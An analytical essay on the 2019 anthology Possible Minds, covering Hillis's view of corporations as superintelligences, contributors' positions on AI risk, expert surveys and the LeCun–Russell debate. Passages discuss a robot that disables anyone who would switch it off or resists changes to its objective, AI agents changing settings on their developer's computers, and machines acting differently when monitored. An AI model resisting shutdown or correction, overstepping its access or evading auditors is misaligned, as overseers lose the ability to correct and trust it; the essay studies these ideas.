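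### Hillis's first machine intelligences

Hillis, who designed a computer with 64,000 processors in the 1980s, takes up Wiener's remark about "machines of flesh and blood". He describes nation states and corporations as hybrid superintelligences, networks of people who can act together because of information technology. They know more than any individual, make more complicated plans and have far more resources.

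These systems also have goals of their own. Hillis imagines an oil company whose bonuses and procedures lead it to sacrifice safety for earnings, even though its leaders and staff all care about the environment. He once complimented a chief executive on his company's contribution to disaster relief, and the executive replied that they had decided to do more such things "to make our brand more likeable". Hillis insists that "what General Motors is trying to do" is not a metaphor, because the company's goals direct its actions. Dennett's intentional stance supports the same conclusion, since it is often easier to predict a company from its aims than from the wishes of everyone inside it.

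Hillis thinks one of the most important questions is how pure machine superintelligences will relate to these older ones. He imagines four possibilities:

| Whose goals the machines serve | What might follow |
|---|---|
| Nation states | American and Chinese AIs fight over resources for their governments |
| Corporations | Companies keep rival AIs behind firewalls, and states come to depend on them |
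| The machines' own | AIs treat people as tools or ignore them, and see states and companies as threats |
| Humanity's | AI gives individuals the knowledge and analysis that only large organisations had |

In 2019 Hillis thought the world was following his corporate scenario, and he was right. Companies owned the leading models of 2026, although his list of likely owners included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. He also expected power to shift from states to corporations. That had happened only in part, since the industry employees who wanted a slower pace in July 2026 addressed their letter to the US government. The corporate scenario also assumes that companies can make their machines share their goals, but OpenAI's agents changed settings on OpenAI's own research computers.

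Hillis hopes for the last possibility and calls it plausible, because people have some choice in what they build. He does not say why companies that pay for the machines would let them serve everyone.

### Where the comparison holds

Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, a talk from the 2018 conference, made the stronger claim that no individual can control such an organisation. He relied on Ashby's law, the first of the three that George Dyson lists. In its simplest form, it says that

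number of different outcomes ≥ number of different disturbances ÷ number of available responses

If a company can face 1,000 kinds of situation and its shareholders have 10 possible responses, the shareholders cannot narrow the results to fewer than 100. But as Hillis's essay points out, a controller needs to track only what matters to its goals. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. If all 100 results are acceptable to the shareholders, they have as much control as they want. The law therefore doesn't show that organisations are uncontrollable, but it does help explain why the oil company's directors will have trouble preventing spills if they measure only earnings.

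At the conference, Alison Gopnik objected that people had become much healthier since industrial companies appeared, so the companies' goals could not have been badly out of line with ours. Seth Lloyd answered that between 1730 and 1850 the English grew shorter and died younger as they moved from the countryside to the factories. Both can be right, since health can improve over two centuries even if it worsens for several generations. Gopnik also asked why the present should be a turning point when Josiah Wedgwood was already enforcing uniform policies in his pottery in 1780.

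Tom Griffiths gave the best answer to technology companies, which often say that they are only doing better what others have always done. He said that doing it better can be what reveals the harm. A newspaper competes clumsily for readers' attention, while Facebook's feed measures what holds each person's attention and adjusts, so it produces more of what the company wants and more of the side effects. Inefficiency used to protect people, as in Hillis's example of the employee who quietly breaks a rule because it is unkind or makes no sense. Once the rule is in the software, she cannot help the customer even if she wants to.

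### Where it fails

Corporations are slower than machines. A company has to hold meetings to change course, and regulators can usually keep up with it. The quality of its thinking is also limited. Ten thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably lose to a grandmaster, who would lose to a program on a phone. So people's survival alongside corporations is weak evidence that they would survive a machine that outthinks everyone.

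The most important difference is that companies and states need people. Hillis writes that they have to keep their members cooperative because they could not function without them. Suppose a harmful plan needs 50 employees, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If 50 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will tend to make the same choice. In the extreme case, where either all of them refuse or none do, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Copies could also make an organisation safer if the model reliably refused to do harm, but its safety would then depend on that one model.

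The economist Glen Weyl similarly counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He argued that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable. This fits the sum above, in which employees are a safety mechanism as well as a cost.

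Hillis told the conference that people should stop worrying about hypothetical machines and work out how to control the superintelligences they already have, which "ought to be an easier job". It probably is easier, but as he said, companies were already using AI to strengthen themselves. Each job they give to AI removes a person who might have objected. Companies could therefore gradually turn into the machines he called hypothetical, without anybody deciding to build an independent superintelligence.

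### Pentland and Galison on judgment

Alex Pentland, who studies social networks at MIT, is more hopeful about joining people to machines. In *The Human Strategy*, his essay for the book, he asks what would happen if people replaced the units in a neural network and feedback strengthened the connections that helped. He says that groups decide well when members look at what is popular among people like them and copy it only if it seems good for themselves. Propaganda defeats this by faking popularity. If 300 of 1,000 people like a plan, adding 600 fake supporters raises its apparent support from 30 per cent to 56 per cent (900 of 1,600).

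Pentland therefore wants networks of data that a broad community has checked. He would also record the inputs and outputs of every decision by an algorithm or a government office, so that outsiders can test whether it is fair. He says this is "not hard to do". That may be true of loan applications, where an auditor can compare similar people, but it is harder for an AI agent that faces a new situation each time. His proposal that employees wear digital badges recording who talks to whom would also give companies more of the information that Brooks wants to keep from them.

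Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, writes about "algorists", people who think that removing human judgment makes a decision objective. He reports their best evidence, a 1996 review in which formulas predicted outcomes at least as accurately as experts in 128 of 136 studies. Many American states have since adopted algorithms for sentencing and parole.

Galison answers with the history of scientific atlases. In the eighteenth century, artists corrected a specimen's flaws to show an ideal skeleton or leaf. From the 1830s, scientists prided themselves on not interfering, even when a microscope discoloured the edge of an image. By the mid-twentieth century, they had found that trained people read brain recordings and sorted particle tracks better than any fixed procedure. Objectivity was one virtue among several, and it sometimes conflicted with accuracy.

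That last stage is out of date, as Frank Wilczek mentions in the same book that AI already reconstructs particle collisions from their tracks. But Galison's argument about courts does not depend on whether people or algorithms are more accurate. If a company treats its formula as a trade secret, a defendant cannot challenge the reason for a ten-year sentence. The formula may also use an address as a stand-in for race. Suppose it adds two points for living in a district where 60 per cent of one racial group and 10 per cent of another live. The first group would score one point higher on average, even if the two groups behaved identically. Pentland's records would help expose this if courts required them.

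### Ramakrishnan on work and rivals

Ramakrishnan expects machine learning to eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs, including many in accountancy, law and medicine. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour week. Productivity rose, but people kept working long hours, many of them in what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". Ramakrishnan concludes that new jobs may appear but not be worth doing. He notes that the first industrial revolution took almost a century to make most people better off, when most of them could not vote, and doubts that today's voters would wait so long. He considers a basic income, or using the wealth from automation to pay for work in the arts and social care.

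He thinks people fear AI because they believe intelligence makes them special. To him, intelligence is one survival mechanism among others, like digestion. He says bacteria are far more resilient than humans and that computers will never be "the overlords of bacteria".

This may explain why people find a clever machine more insulting than a strong one, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken. Russell's comparison with gorillas suggests that people have a practical reason to fear being outmatched, in addition to vanity. Bacteria would also survive a nuclear war, but that does not make people less afraid of one.

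### Selinger's complaint

The philosopher Evan Selinger reviewed *Possible Minds* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in October 2019 (text at downes.ca). He regrets that Brockman did not prioritize political economy when choosing authors. He thinks Tallinn notices that big corporations are machines with interests of their own but ignores how to limit their power. Selinger prefers the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2017 argument that when technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI, they are describing their own way of doing business.

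In a note on the review at downes.ca, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes quotes Selinger's charge that the authors "mostly underplay or quickly move past" the consequences of corporate ambition. Downes also wrongly calls Chiang a contributor; the book's table of contents does not list him.

Selinger's charge is too broad as a description of what the contributors noticed. He praises Brooks's call for moral leadership but does not mention Hillis, whose whole essay is about organisations that escape their makers' control. He cites Ramakrishnan only on mathematical theorems that no human can understand, although Ramakrishnan also warns that most governments may already be powerless against a few multinationals. Kaiser also writes about companies that profit from people's data.

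Selinger is more convincing about what to do. Brooks offers one sentence on legislation and leadership, and Hillis only expresses hope. Ramakrishnan suggests that individuals should own their data and be free to take it to a competitor, but he expects the companies to use their influence to block regulation. Pentland, who has sat on an advisory board for Google, is relaxed about great fortunes because American ones have usually disappeared within a few generations. None of them explains how to make a powerful company accept a limit it has the money to resist.

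## How the twenty-five divide and what that shows about opinion in 2019

Penguin advertised a split between three authors who fear AI and three who "have a very different view". Eleven of the other nineteen essays take neither side on whether people might lose control of machines.

### The count

The table below sorts the essays by their answers to three questions. It uses the text of Brockman's 2018 draft, except for the Jones and Wolfram entries, which are based on the sentences that represent them on Brockman's web page for the book.

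An essay counts as answering a question if it states an answer or if its argument depends on one. Jokes, hints and the opinions of people it quotes do not count, and doubtful cases go under "does not say". If an essay discusses several dangers without ranking them, the one it discusses at greatest length counts as its main danger. Companies do not count as machines, although Hillis would say they should.

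| Question | Answer | Essays | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human-level AI possible? | Yes | 12 | Pearl, Russell, Dyson, Dennett, Wilczek, Tegmark, Tallinn, Deutsch, Griffiths, Hillis, Church, Wolfram |
| | No | 0 | |
| | Does not say | 13 | Lloyd, Brooks, Pinker, Dragan, Anderson, Kaiser, Gershenfeld, Ramakrishnan, Pentland, Obrist, Gopnik, Galison, Jones |
| Is loss of control to machines a serious danger? | Yes | 6 | Russell, Dyson, Tegmark, Tallinn, Griffiths, Hillis |
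| | No, or no worse than familiar dangers | 7 | Lloyd, Dennett, Pinker, Deutsch, Pentland, Gopnik, Church |
| | Does not say | 12 | Pearl, Brooks, Wilczek, Dragan, Anderson, Kaiser, Gershenfeld, Ramakrishnan, Obrist, Galison, Jones, Wolfram |
| What is the main danger? | Machines with the wrong goals or beyond control | 6 | Russell, Dyson, Tegmark, Tallinn, Griffiths, Dragan |
| | What people and organisations do with machines | 9 | Lloyd, Brooks, Pinker, Deutsch, Kaiser, Hillis, Pentland, Obrist, Gopnik |
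| | Trust in machines that people misjudge or cannot inspect | 3 | Pearl, Dennett, Galison |
| | Something else | 3 | Gershenfeld (self-reproducing machines), Ramakrishnan (lost work), Church (wrongs done to new minds) |
| | Names none | 4 | Wilczek, Anderson, Jones, Wolfram |

None of the twenty-five says that human-level AI is impossible. Obrist comes nearest, writing in a heading that computers can't replace the artist, and Ramakrishnan thinks the hype about AGI "smacks of science fiction", but neither rules it out. Pinker rejects the question because he thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human intelligence. Pearl counts as thinking human-level AI is possible because he describes what a machine would need to reach that level. Wolfram does too, because he thinks people may achieve immortality digitally, which would take a machine that can do whatever a human mind does.

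All six authors who see a serious danger of losing control think human-level AI is possible, but so do Dennett, Deutsch and Church, who play down that danger. These three therefore disagree with Russell and Tegmark about what goals such machines would have and what people would let them do.

Four essays are the hardest to classify on the question of control. Dragan writes that a robot with a badly written reward might resist correction, but her examples are mostly cars and household robots. Gershenfeld calls self-reproducing machines "potentially much scarier" than out-of-control AI and then predicts that people will muddle through. Pentland says that people are scared of AI and perhaps should be, but adds that all the worries about AI are the same as those about today's governments. Hillis credits Wiener with recognising the danger of intelligent machines, but spends most of his essay on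 companies and states. Classifying all four differently would still leave fewer than ten authors on either side.

An author's profession somewhat predicts whether they worry about AI. The nine authors in computing, robotics and the technology business split three to one in favour of worrying, and the other sixteen split six to three against. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, but they do not fit the idea that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

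Five of the essays have had little or no mention so far:

- Wolfram expects the sharpest break in history to come when people achieve "effective human immortality", by biology or by computer.
- Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, compares the training of a neural network to a mosquito following a scent, since both move step by step along a slope and can get stuck short of the goal.
- Gershenfeld explains AI's progress by the growth of networks and computing power, and describes his laboratory's attempt to make a machine that can assemble itself.
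- Obrist reports what artists think, including the film-maker Hito Steyerl, who worries about "artificial stupidity" such as crude Twitter bots that sway elections.
- Jones writes about artists whose cybernetic works show lifelike behaviour that the AI of the time could not.

### Two to four decades

According to a common summary of the book, several of its authors put AGI two to four decades away. The claim seems to come from Rich Lord's review in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* on 23 February 2019. The website Mind Matters, in its own review, quotes Lord as saying that several of the writers thought AI was that far from "matching the power of the human brain".

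The range is Lloyd's, and he applies it to raw computing power, which he measures in bits and bit flips. He extrapolates from a doubling every two years, so

growth in computing power = 2^(years ÷ 2)

Computing power would grow by a factor of about a thousand in twenty years (ten doublings) and about a million in forty (twenty doublings). Lloyd's range is so wide because estimates of the brain's processing power differ that much. He also argues that raw power is not the same as skill, so his range is weak evidence for AGI by 2059.

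Other authors in Brockman's draft do say something about timing, but they are not forecasting the same event:

| Author | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Computers match the brain's raw processing power | Two to four decades |
| Tegmark, citing a survey | AI reaches overall human ability | Better than even odds by 2040–50 |
| Tallinn | Human brains stop being the main force shaping the future | Within "decades" |
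| Wilczek | Engineers match the brain's remaining advantages | Many decades, but few centuries |
| Hillis | People build superintelligence without human components | "Close" |
| Griffiths | Superintelligent AI | Perhaps still a long way off |

Tegmark's dates come closest to the summary, since 2040–50 was 21 to 31 years away, but he was reporting other people's forecasts. Lord's sentence is defensible if "power" means processing power, although his next sentences are about creativity and purpose, which Lloyd's figure doesn't cover.

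### What the reviewers reported

Other reviewers also made the book seem more uniform than it is. Kirkus Reviews said that readers would "not find a better introduction". It also said that Tegmark, Wilczek and Russell all worry that a superintelligent machine will share the human goal of self-preservation and disable its off-switch. Of the three, only Russell argues in the book that a machine would do this, and he says that it would have nothing to do with an instinct for self-preservation. Wilczek looks forward to several generations in which people and increasingly capable machines live side by side.

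*Publishers Weekly*, quoted on Brockman's web page, said that the authors disagree on the answers but agree on the question: "what dangers might AI present to humankind?" That describes Brockman's purpose better than it describes the essays. Four of them name no danger, and Gopnik's is mostly about how children learn. The same page quotes Kenneth Cukier, who called the book "a fascinating map" in *Foreign Affairs* and noticed a respect for the human mind throughout.

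The least favourable review appeared on Mind Matters, a site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. The reviewer complained that people are more interested in glamorous, unrealised calamities than in the harm China's government was already doing with surveillance. That may be a fair criticism of the public, but nine of the book's essays are mainly about what people do with machines, while six are mainly about machines beyond control.

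The site makes a better point when it asks what would follow if reasoning is not calculation and thinking machines are impossible. None of the twenty-five defends that view, although it has had serious supporters in philosophy, such as John Searle, whom Dennett mentions and dismisses. But the site's evidence for it is weak. The review cites the engineer Eric Holloway, who compares the 10 trillion operations a second of the Go program AlphaGo Zero with an estimated 50 for a human player, and it uses the gap to question whether the two are doing the same thing at all. The 50 can only count conscious steps, because the brain has billions of neurons working at the same time.

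Kelsey Piper reviewed the book for *Vox* in March 2019, together with Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of interviews with AI researchers. She focused on the disagreement, under a headline saying that experts can't agree on how AI will change people's lives, "and that could be a problem".

A dispute between experts can be a reason to act, though people often treat it as a reason to wait. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other half put it at zero. Someone with no way to choose between them should plan for a chance of about 5 per cent, which is far more than most people would accept from an aircraft or a power station.

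### How far the essays answer each other

Twenty-five essays make 300 possible pairs. Six authors call loss of control a serious danger and seven play it down, so the number of pairs that contradict each other on that question is

6 × 7 = 42

or 14 per cent. A reader who picked two essays at random would usually find them discussing different things.

Direct replies are rare. Tegmark and Lloyd both refer to other contributors without naming them, and Pinker complains in general terms that several contributors amplify Wiener's "dire worries". Russell names Brooks, but he is answering something Brooks had published on his own website. Deutsch gives the clearest reply to another essay in the book, quoting Dennett's argument that robots are too invulnerable to make promises and then disputing it. Both agree that people should not fear a robot takeover, so even this exchange is between two contributors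 on the same side of Penguin's division.

Pinker and Russell directly disagree about whether a clever machine could misread its instructions, and they kept arguing about it after the book came out. Pinker and Tegmark disagree less about engineering than they seem to. Tegmark wants engineers to work out in advance everything that could go wrong, and Pinker says that they already test and improve what they build. Tegmark is giving advice, while Pinker is making a prediction that would be more likely to come true if engineers took that advice. They still disagree about whether engineers would take such precautions without anyone sounding an alarm.

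The authors also disagree about whether people need to understand the machines they use. Penguin did not advertise this disagreement, and it divides them differently. Pearl says people do need to understand them. He accepts that nobody understands the brain either, but argues that people can work with each other because their brains function the same way. They can teach and question each other in a shared language, which he did not expect to be possible with a program like AlphaGo. Ramakrishnan is also disturbed by the thought of science that no scientist can follow. His laboratory produces more than a terabyte of data a day, and until recently he at least knew what the programs that analysed it were doing.

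Gershenfeld takes the opposite view. He once managed a project that paired data scientists with AI pioneers, and he calls it "a miserable experience in moving goalposts". Whenever the data scientists solved one of the pioneers' old problems, the pioneers said it did not count because nobody had learned anything from the solution. They asked what use a chess computer was if it could not explain how it played. Gershenfeld answers that it can play chess. He thinks people come to trust both brains and chips by testing them, and seldom by looking inside. Dyson's third law goes further and implies that nobody could understand an intelligent machine.

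Each side is right about a different situation. Testing is enough for a chess program, because the rules of chess stay the same, but it is less reliable when the world changes after the tests. Pentland's records of inputs and outputs are a compromise. Auditors could use them without examining the machine's inner workings, but they might not catch a machine that behaves differently when it detects that it is being monitored.

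Russell and Dyson both fear losing control, but Russell wants proofs of safety, which puts him closer to Pearl than to Dyson on this question. Dennett would have AI makers search for and publish their systems' faults, so he is closer to Russell than the advertising suggests.

On 25 February 2019, six days after publication, Brockman interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell on stage at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco, at the Long Now seminar on his book. By the count above, one of the three fears losing control of AI, one plays down that danger, and one does not discuss it in the book. Kevin Kelly, a member of Long Now's board, hosted the discussion afterwards. Russell's essay had rebutted Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. The event therefore brought together people who had been arguing in writing, which the book hardly does.

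### Whom Brockman asked

According to the biographies on Brockman's page, fourteen of the twenty-five authors were at three universities: eight at MIT (Lloyd, Brooks, Wilczek, Tegmark, Kaiser, Gershenfeld, Pentland and Jones), three at Berkeley (Russell, Dragan and Gopnik) and three at Harvard (Pinker, Galison and Church). Three of the authors were women, and none of the biographies mentions a post in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

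Brockman did not try to draw a representative sample. In the draft of his introduction, he says he wanted leading members of the mainstream "along with the dissidents". That is a sensible way to collect arguments but a poor way to measure how many people hold them. He also says those who came to his meetings had all thought seriously about AI for their entire careers. That can't be true of all the authors, since Ramakrishnan is known for his work on the structure of the ribosome and Obrist runs a gallery.

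Brockman's business also helped shape the list. Kirkus Reviews says that he is a leading literary agent for scientists as well as the publisher of Edge, so prominent thinkers "are not inclined to refuse" him. He could most easily ask people who already wrote for the public. Researchers who published only technical papers, however important, were less likely to know him.

Even if Brockman had picked 25 names out of a hat, the sample would be too small for precise conclusions. If half of all experts held some opinion, the share in a random sample of 25 would typically fall anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent:

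margin of error ≈ 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) = 0.2

This allows only for chance, and choosing people from one circle adds an error that no formula can estimate.

The biographies list nobody at a leading deep-learning company. Ford, by contrast, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had done most to make deep learning work, as well as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for his collection. In its review of Brockman's book, Mind Matters counts only three experts who appear in both collections: Brooks, Pearl and Russell.

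Ford also asked his 23 interviewees to name a year by which they gave AGI at least an even chance. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. The earliest date was 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from Brooks. The two books don't establish that Brockman's contributors expected AGI sooner than Ford's interviewees, within forty years rather than eighty, because only Ford asked everyone for a date.

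The lack of people from the companies probably affected the book's account of the technology. Pearl, Deutsch and Gopnik all argue that the methods of the time lacked something essential. Pentland agrees, and in Brockman's draft he calls the learning algorithms "dead simple stupid" and wants to replace their artificial neurons with units that already contain some physics or knowledge of how people behave. He expects such a system to need far less data.

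Gershenfeld's essay is the only one that makes scale its main subject. He compares AI to a search for lost keys. If the keys could be in any of 10 rooms in each of 10 buildings in each of 10 cities, there are 1,000 rooms to search, and each new uncertainty multiplies the work by ten. No computer can search every possibility in a real street or conversation. He says that deep networks avoid this problem by learning where to look, and that steadily enlarging a network exponentially increases what it can represent. Growing internet traffic supplied the data, and better chips supplied the computing power.

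On 14 February 2019, five days before the book came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model about ten times larger than its predecessor and trained on about ten times as much text. The company was betting on the trend that Gershenfeld had described. Someone from OpenAI or DeepMind might have argued for that bet in the book. Gershenfeld himself drew a different lesson from the trend. He expected "the current mania" to give way to something more significant, the merging of artificial and natural intelligence.

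Edge, through which Brockman knew many of the contributors, depended heavily on one donor. In September 2019, BuzzFeed News reported from Edge's tax filings that Jeffrey Epstein's foundations had given it $638,000 of the roughly $857,000 it had received since 2001, or about three-quarters. These figures do not show that Epstein paid for the book, which a commercial publisher released, and they are not evidence about any of its contributors.

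### What researchers said when someone asked them all

Surveys give a better idea of opinion among AI researchers, though they have faults of their own. Two essays in Brockman's draft rely on them. Tegmark cites the one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and Tallinn cites *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. The second of these became the first in a series:

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Year with an even chance |
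|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people | A machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–50 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors at two machine-learning conferences | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | About 300 conference authors | Machines that can do almost every task people do now | 2060 |
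| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | The same as in 2016 | 2047 |

Tegmark chose the available survey that gave the earliest dates for AGI. About two-thirds of its respondents had attended conferences on AGI or on the theory of AI, and people who attend AGI conferences are more likely than most to expect AGI. The larger 2016 survey would have been a better guide by 2019, and it put the date for an even chance of AGI at least a decade later.

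The wording affects the answers even more than the sample does. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. An occupation is just a set of tasks, so the answers should have been similar. The median answer was 122 years for occupations and 45 years for tasks. The 77-year difference suggests that most respondents had no settled forecast.

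In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. Nearly all of Brockman's authors lived in the United States or Britain. A book by 25 authors from Beijing, Seoul and Tokyo might have given readers a different impression of how soon they should prepare for such machines.

The 2016 survey summarized Russell's argument about the danger of AI and asked respondents whether it pointed to an important problem. Tallinn's figure of 40 per cent counts those who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Another 31 per cent called it moderately important. About seven in ten of the machine-learning researchers surveyed therefore considered the problem at least moderately important, more than Tallinn claimed. The median respondent nevertheless put the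 chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at only 5 per cent.

The book, in which six of the 25 contributors see a serious danger, therefore does not exaggerate how worried researchers were in 2019. If anything, a reader of Pinker, Brooks and Dennett could conclude that only a few physicists and programmers were worried, when a large minority in the field already were.

Researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive hardly changed between 2016 and 2019, but seeing more capable machines then made them expect it much sooner. The 2023 survey, taken a year after ChatGPT appeared, gave 2047 as the date by which AGI had an even chance of arriving. The typical researcher did not become much more afraid of it. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, although between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least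 a 10 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

Doubts about the method lasted longer. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76 per cent of the 475 people who answered its survey thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. Most respondents therefore held a view close to the one Pearl and Gopnik had expressed six years earlier. But researchers in the field have often had to make large revisions to their forecasts, and a majority of them can be wrong about what a method will do.

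### LeCun and Russell in autumn 2019

After the book came out, some people it had left out joined the argument in public. In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued, much as Pinker does in his essay, that a machine would have no drive to dominate unless somebody built it in. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell objected, and Bengio and others joined the discussion.

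Russell replied with his example of a coffee-fetching robot, this time adding a button that would disable anyone who might switch the robot off. If the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, its best plan includes pressing the button.

LeCun did not dispute this. He answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said that if a machine misbehaved unexpectedly, engineers could add a new term to its objective, as societies pass new laws. He also thought a second machine, designed only to stop the first, would beat it.

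His point about coffee is sound, since a machine has nothing to defend once its task ends, but it doesn't help with a goal that never ends, such as keeping people on a website. Adding terms later is also harder than he suggests, because a machine can have the same reason to resist a change to its objective as to resist being switched off. Suppose a machine expects to score 100 under its current objective, and its engineers want to add a safeguard that would reduce its score to 90, as measured by that objective. The machine will avoid the change if it can.

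The exchange was more direct than anything in the book and went further in a few days. Both sides accepted the coffee example and could see that they disagreed about designers. LeCun expected designers to be competent, while Russell did not want to depend on that. The exchange also shows that Pinker's view had support within the field, since LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and had just shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton.

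### Who signed what later

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and LeCun did not. At least four of Brockman's authors signed: Russell, Tegmark, Tallinn and Dennett. Russell and Tegmark also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

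Of those four names, only Dennett's is surprising, because Penguin had put him in the other camp and he never came to believe that machines would enslave people. But the sentence gives no cause of extinction, so someone who feared that counterfeit people would destroy the trust a civilisation needs could sign it alongside someone who feared a machine with the wrong objective.
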